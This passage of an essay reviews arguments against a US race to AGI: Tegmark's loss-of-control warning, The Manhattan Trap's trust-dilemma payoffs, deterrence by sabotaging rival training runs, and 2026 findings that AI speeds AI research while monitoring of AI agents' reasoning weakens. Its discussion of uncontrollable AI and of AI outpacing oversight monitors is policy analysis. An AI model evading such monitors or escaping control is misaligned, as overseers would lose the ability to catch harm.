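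Days before Trump left for Shenzhen, his administration closed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centers. The rivalry clearly continues. But a secret race would be easier to start if the two governments were not speaking, and a US program aimed at dominance would put their new dialogue at risk. There was less dialogue to lose in November 2024, when the Commission made its recommendation.

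### Whether the safety community had fed the race

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who fund or work on AI safety discuss their plans, the Commission's report started an argument about whether the community was partly to blame. One commenter had cried about it all day and wrote that "we contributed to this". Many important people had read Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", and the commenter thought "a non-trivial fraction" of his influence and intellectual growth came from the community and its ideas. Another replied that nobody in the community had made him write the chapter about competing with China, and that his mentors had surely not hoped for an arms race. The second commenter added that physicists in the 1930s had also trained the people who later built the bomb, and was unsure whether better norms among those physicists would have prevented it.

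Aschenbrenner's essay came out five months before the Commission's report and plausibly influenced it, but nobody in the thread showed that Kuiken or his colleagues had relied on the essay. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, a podcast episode about a trip to China, has since made a similar charge, listing "Situational Awareness" and the later scenario "AI 2027" among works that help bring about the race they describe.

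Forum users also disagreed about export controls on advanced chips, which many AI policy people in the community had supported. One commenter called the controls a declaration of hostility that pushed the two economies apart, and argued that hardly any policy could be worse for preventing an arms race. Another would not go that far but had long thought the controls would worsen race dynamics.

Hsu's trip gives them some support. Many people in China told him that the American controls had only helped Chinese companies, by forcing the domestic chip industry to coordinate. But the controls also limit how many chips Beijing could give to an AGI program if it wanted one, which is why Todd thought an American project would need stricter controls. The controls may have made China more willing to race but less able to. The gap in computing power suggests that they were still greatly limiting China's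 ability to race at the end of 2026. That effect will shrink if Chinese chipmakers catch up, and the resentment may last longer.

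## Why critics thought winning the race would not bring security

Even if China was racing in 2024, the United States had reason to race only if winning would make it safer. Tegmark thought the winner would lose control of its AGI. Gwern accepted that the winner might keep control but asked what it would do next. Later critics expected China to attack an American project that looked likely to succeed.

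### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Tegmark wrote that an AGI could do AI research, and he expected it to improve and copy itself "at a terrifying rate". He wrote that the leading AI experts agree that nobody can predict, control or reliably align such a system. He argued that a race would leave no opportunity to solve these problems and would give each side every incentive to hand decisions over to the AI. The winner would therefore have an AI it could not control, which might already be running the systems that keep the country secure.

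Tegmark's claim about AI research follows from the definition of AGI, but his claim about speed does not. Even a brilliant AI researcher has to wait for chips and experiments, and Tegmark didn't explain why this wouldn't slow it down. He relied entirely on the experts for the claim that nobody can control AGI. His claim about races rests on the familiar argument that each side loses ground when it stops to test, but "no opportunity" is too strong. A country with a two-year lead could spend one of those years on safety and still finish first. Supporters of racing often cite this buffer as a reason to go fast.

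Tegmark cited a 2023 statement as evidence of a scientific consensus. Its signatories, who included many leading researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wanted the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority. They did not say that control was impossible, and the three executives went on building more capable systems. Katzke and Futerman (2024) cited the same statement in *The Manhattan Trap* for a more modest claim, that experts are divided on how hard an ASI would be to control but many take the risk extremely seriously. This describes the field better, and it is still a strong reason not to start a crash program without a safety plan.

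Tegmark's charge of "scientific fraud" doesn't hold up. He accused the Commission of suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable, but its report never discusses whether it is. The Commission did seem to assume so, because a country gains little by "acquiring" a capability it can't control. But fraud means deceiving people about the evidence, and the Commission presented none, so negligence would have been a fairer charge.

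Tegmark's alternative was to strengthen American industry, science, education, health care and defense with Tool AI. For example, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins can help a drug company but can't run one. The United States could follow this policy without China's agreement. However, some systems are hard to classify. A coding assistant has a particular use and its users direct it, but engineers can also use it to build the next AI system. Tegmark didn't address this case in his short statement, and it became much more important over the next two years.

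### Kuiken's answer

When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken said he preferred an American AGI to a Chinese one, but added that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that "we're gonna have to confront those issues". Schriver, asked about regulation, was more worried that the United States would be "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

Kuiken was comparing two governments that each control their own AGI, and most of the critics would probably share his preference. But if nobody controls the AGI, it matters much less which country built it. He could have argued instead that someone will build AGI soon anyway and that an American project would be more careful. That might be true, but the recommendation set no safety conditions to make it careful.

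Kuiken also assumed there would be time to deal with the risks as they came up. If AI research speeds up sharply near the end, people need to discuss those risks before the program starts. He didn't say who would have the authority to pause the program, or what test result would justify a pause.

### What the winner would do with a year's lead

In a comment that Lovely reprinted in Obsolete, Gwern set aside the control problem and imagined the United States getting AGI a year or two before China. Chinese leaders, now knowing that AGI was possible, would declare a national emergency and start a crash program, copying or stealing whatever they could. Gwern asked what would happen then.

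Gwern listed some options for that year. The United States could hack Chinese AI programs on a huge scale, or persuade the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and enforce the ban with air strikes. It could license its AGI to China to buy it off. Or it could do nothing and enjoy economic growth above 10 percent until the Chinese AGIs arrived. Most of the options that would preserve the lead are acts of war. Gwern also thought that planning to ask the AGIs for ideas was unserious, because the only workable plans might be ones the government was unwilling to carry out.

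The atomic bomb is a partial precedent. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) points out that the United States was the only country with the bomb for four years. This gave it unparalleled influence, but the Soviet Union built its own bomb and a dangerous arms race followed. A commissioner could reasonably say that four years of influence were worth having and that coming second would have been worse. Gwern's question is harder to answer for someone who expects winning the race to make the country permanently safe. The usual answer is that AGI would lead quickly to ASI, which would turn a short lead into a decisive military advantage.

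### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman assumed, for the sake of argument, that ASI would let the first country to build it overcome its rivals' armed forces, including their nuclear deterrents. They also assumed that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They argued that these assumptions provide the main reason to race but also make a race extremely dangerous.

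If an American ASI could defeat China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders would see the project as a threat to their country's survival. They might launch a limited attack on American data centers and chip factories rather than accept permanent subordination. Katzke and Futerman saw only three ways to avoid this danger. China might not realize what ASI could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide the project, but its demand for power and chips would probably reveal it, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. Finally, China might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that the American safety buffer would disappear.

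The weakest part of this argument is the idea that Chinese leaders would risk war with a nuclear power because of a forecast. Katzke and Futerman cited a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but its players did not risk losing cities as real leaders would.

"The Manhattan Trap" takes no position on how likely loss of control is, but argues that it would be both more likely and more harmful if the assumptions behind the race were correct. Superintelligence would probably give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very suddenly, because rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene. Sudden growth would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and losing control would be especially dangerous if the system could defeat every army in the world. This argument is more careful than Tegmark's because it doesn't depend on expert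 agreement.

Even if the developers keep control of the ASI, the few people who command it could overpower the rest of their own country. Congress could hardly oversee them, and courts would struggle to enforce a ruling against them. This danger is a problem for Kuiken's case, which rested on American democracy. A private company that built ASI without a government race would concentrate power in much the same way, so the danger is an argument against the Commission's program mainly because a race adds haste and secrecy.

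Katzke and Futerman wrote about artificial superintelligence (ASI), while the Commission asked for AGI. They chose ASI because a country might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from building it first. Someone who expects AGI to have gradual effects can therefore reject their conclusion, but then has much less reason to race. The Commission can't easily make this objection, because its own definition of AGI is close to ASI.

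### Whether two rivals could hold back

Some supporters of racing agree that a race is bad for everyone but think it is unavoidable, because each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China instead face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. The payoffs below are illustrative and show how good each outcome is for one of the countries, with higher numbers being better.

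| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, the average value of holding back is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. The average value of racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half, so imperfect inspections could be enough if they convinced each country that the other was more likely than not to be keeping its word. Katzke and Futerman's example, on the reading that fits their text, gives 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Those numbers lower the threshold to one in nine.

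The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff rises from 3 to 5 in the table, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, one point more than holding back, however much the country trusts its rival. One LessWrong commenter raised essentially this objection, arguing that mutual restraint might be better for both countries' citizens but a government might still prefer to be the only one with ASI.

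Katzke and Futerman could reply that a country racing alone still risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. This argument should persuade a government that takes all three dangers seriously. It is less likely to persuade the officials who would start a race, because they tend to trust their own engineers and government. Kuiken's answer to Axios suggests he would rate the outcome of racing alone fairly highly.

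Distrust can also lead a cautious government to race. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks building ASI carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It builds anyway, because if it holds back there is a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI, which it considers as bad as losing control. If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese ASI to 5 percent, the same government would hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contrasted double-digit risks like this with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, which was at most a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

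Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections might work because an ASI project would need enormous data centers that satellites could see and inspectors could tell apart from most civilian ones. They admit that this would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips. AI Frontiers also suggests monitoring energy use, using outside auditors and building checks into the chips.

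### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues criticized the Commission by name. They pictured its program as a desert compound full of chips and top researchers, which satellites could easily watch and an enemy could attack. They wrote that China "would not sit idle" while the United States built a superintelligence there. The Commission had proposed contracts with companies and named no site, so the compound was their addition. But their argument also applies to large commercial data centers, which are just as exposed. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

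Katzke and Futerman saw the danger of attack as a reason for an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to use it as a deterrent, in a proposal they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this proposal, any country that tries to dominate the others with AI should expect them to disable its project. Its rivals might begin by spying and then covertly corrupt a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, they could attack the power supply or cooling systems with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data center.

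Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a very different remedy from the other critics'. Tegmark thought the United States should give up AGI for its own good, whatever China did. Katzke and Futerman wanted both countries to hold back and check on each other, and doubted that much enforcement would be necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a moratorium would be "toothless" without verification and the threat of force. They also wanted inspections, but expected the threat of sabotage to give countries the leverage to demand them. Under their plan, the United States would keep competing in chips, drones and the economic use of AI.

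Deterrence also has serious problems. Each government would have to recognize when a rival's project had become dangerous, and then stop it without starting a larger war. *Superintelligence Strategy* includes measures to reduce this risk, such as agreeing in advance on what counts as escalation and building data centers far from cities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that sabotage would probably slow AI down rather than stop it permanently. If projects became secure against hackers and saboteurs, governments could deter rivals only by threatening missile strikes.

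Hendrycks and colleagues believed that this kind of deterrence was already the default. As far as is publicly known, China has not attacked an American AI data center, even though American companies have openly pursued superintelligence. This is slight evidence against their view. But outsiders might never hear about covert sabotage, and Beijing may not think superintelligence is close enough to justify an attack.

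### AI research and oversight in 2026

There is now evidence for Tegmark's prediction that AI would speed up AI research. The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gave METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase.

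Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. In this small example of race dynamics, competition between companies prevents the public from checking some of the best evidence about how fast AI is improving.

The finding also helps with the question of speed, which Tegmark left open. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated that AI might have to make researchers about ten times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Progress also depends on computing power, and new ideas get harder to find, so a brilliant AI researcher wouldn't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. But if the speed-up keeps compounding, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration,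 although Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

This doesn't mean that Anthropic had built AGI or lost control of its models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems could not yet design and develop their successors on their own, and it was not inevitable that they would. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

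The evidence on oversight is less reassuring. Developers often use a second AI to monitor an AI agent's actions and written reasoning, so that they can stop it before it does harm. In work for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the conditions that make this monitoring possible (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). They found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected, and wrote that "alignment is not solved".

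That supports Tegmark's claim that there is no reliable way to align advanced AI, at least as of 2026, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. A model that is hard to monitor may still behave well, and Taylor and colleagues tested existing models, not AGI. The critics mainly worried that AI would improve faster than people's ability to oversee it, and these two findings suggest this has started to happen.

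The danger began in a race between companies, without the Commission's program, so rejecting the program did not remove it. Government money would probably have made that race faster. OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 is some evidence against Tegmark's claim that a race leaves no opportunity for safety, though a government program ordered to finish first might be harder to pause.

The 2026 evidence also weakens Katzke and Futerman's case for inspections. They expected an ASI project to look different from most civilian AI development, but Anthropic sells its Claude models to the public and uses the same models to help build their successors. An inspector would therefore need to know what the computers in a data center were doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that AI inspectors could read the code on site and report only whether the facility was breaking the rules. Both governments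 would have to trust the AI inspectors, which would first require some progress on alignment.
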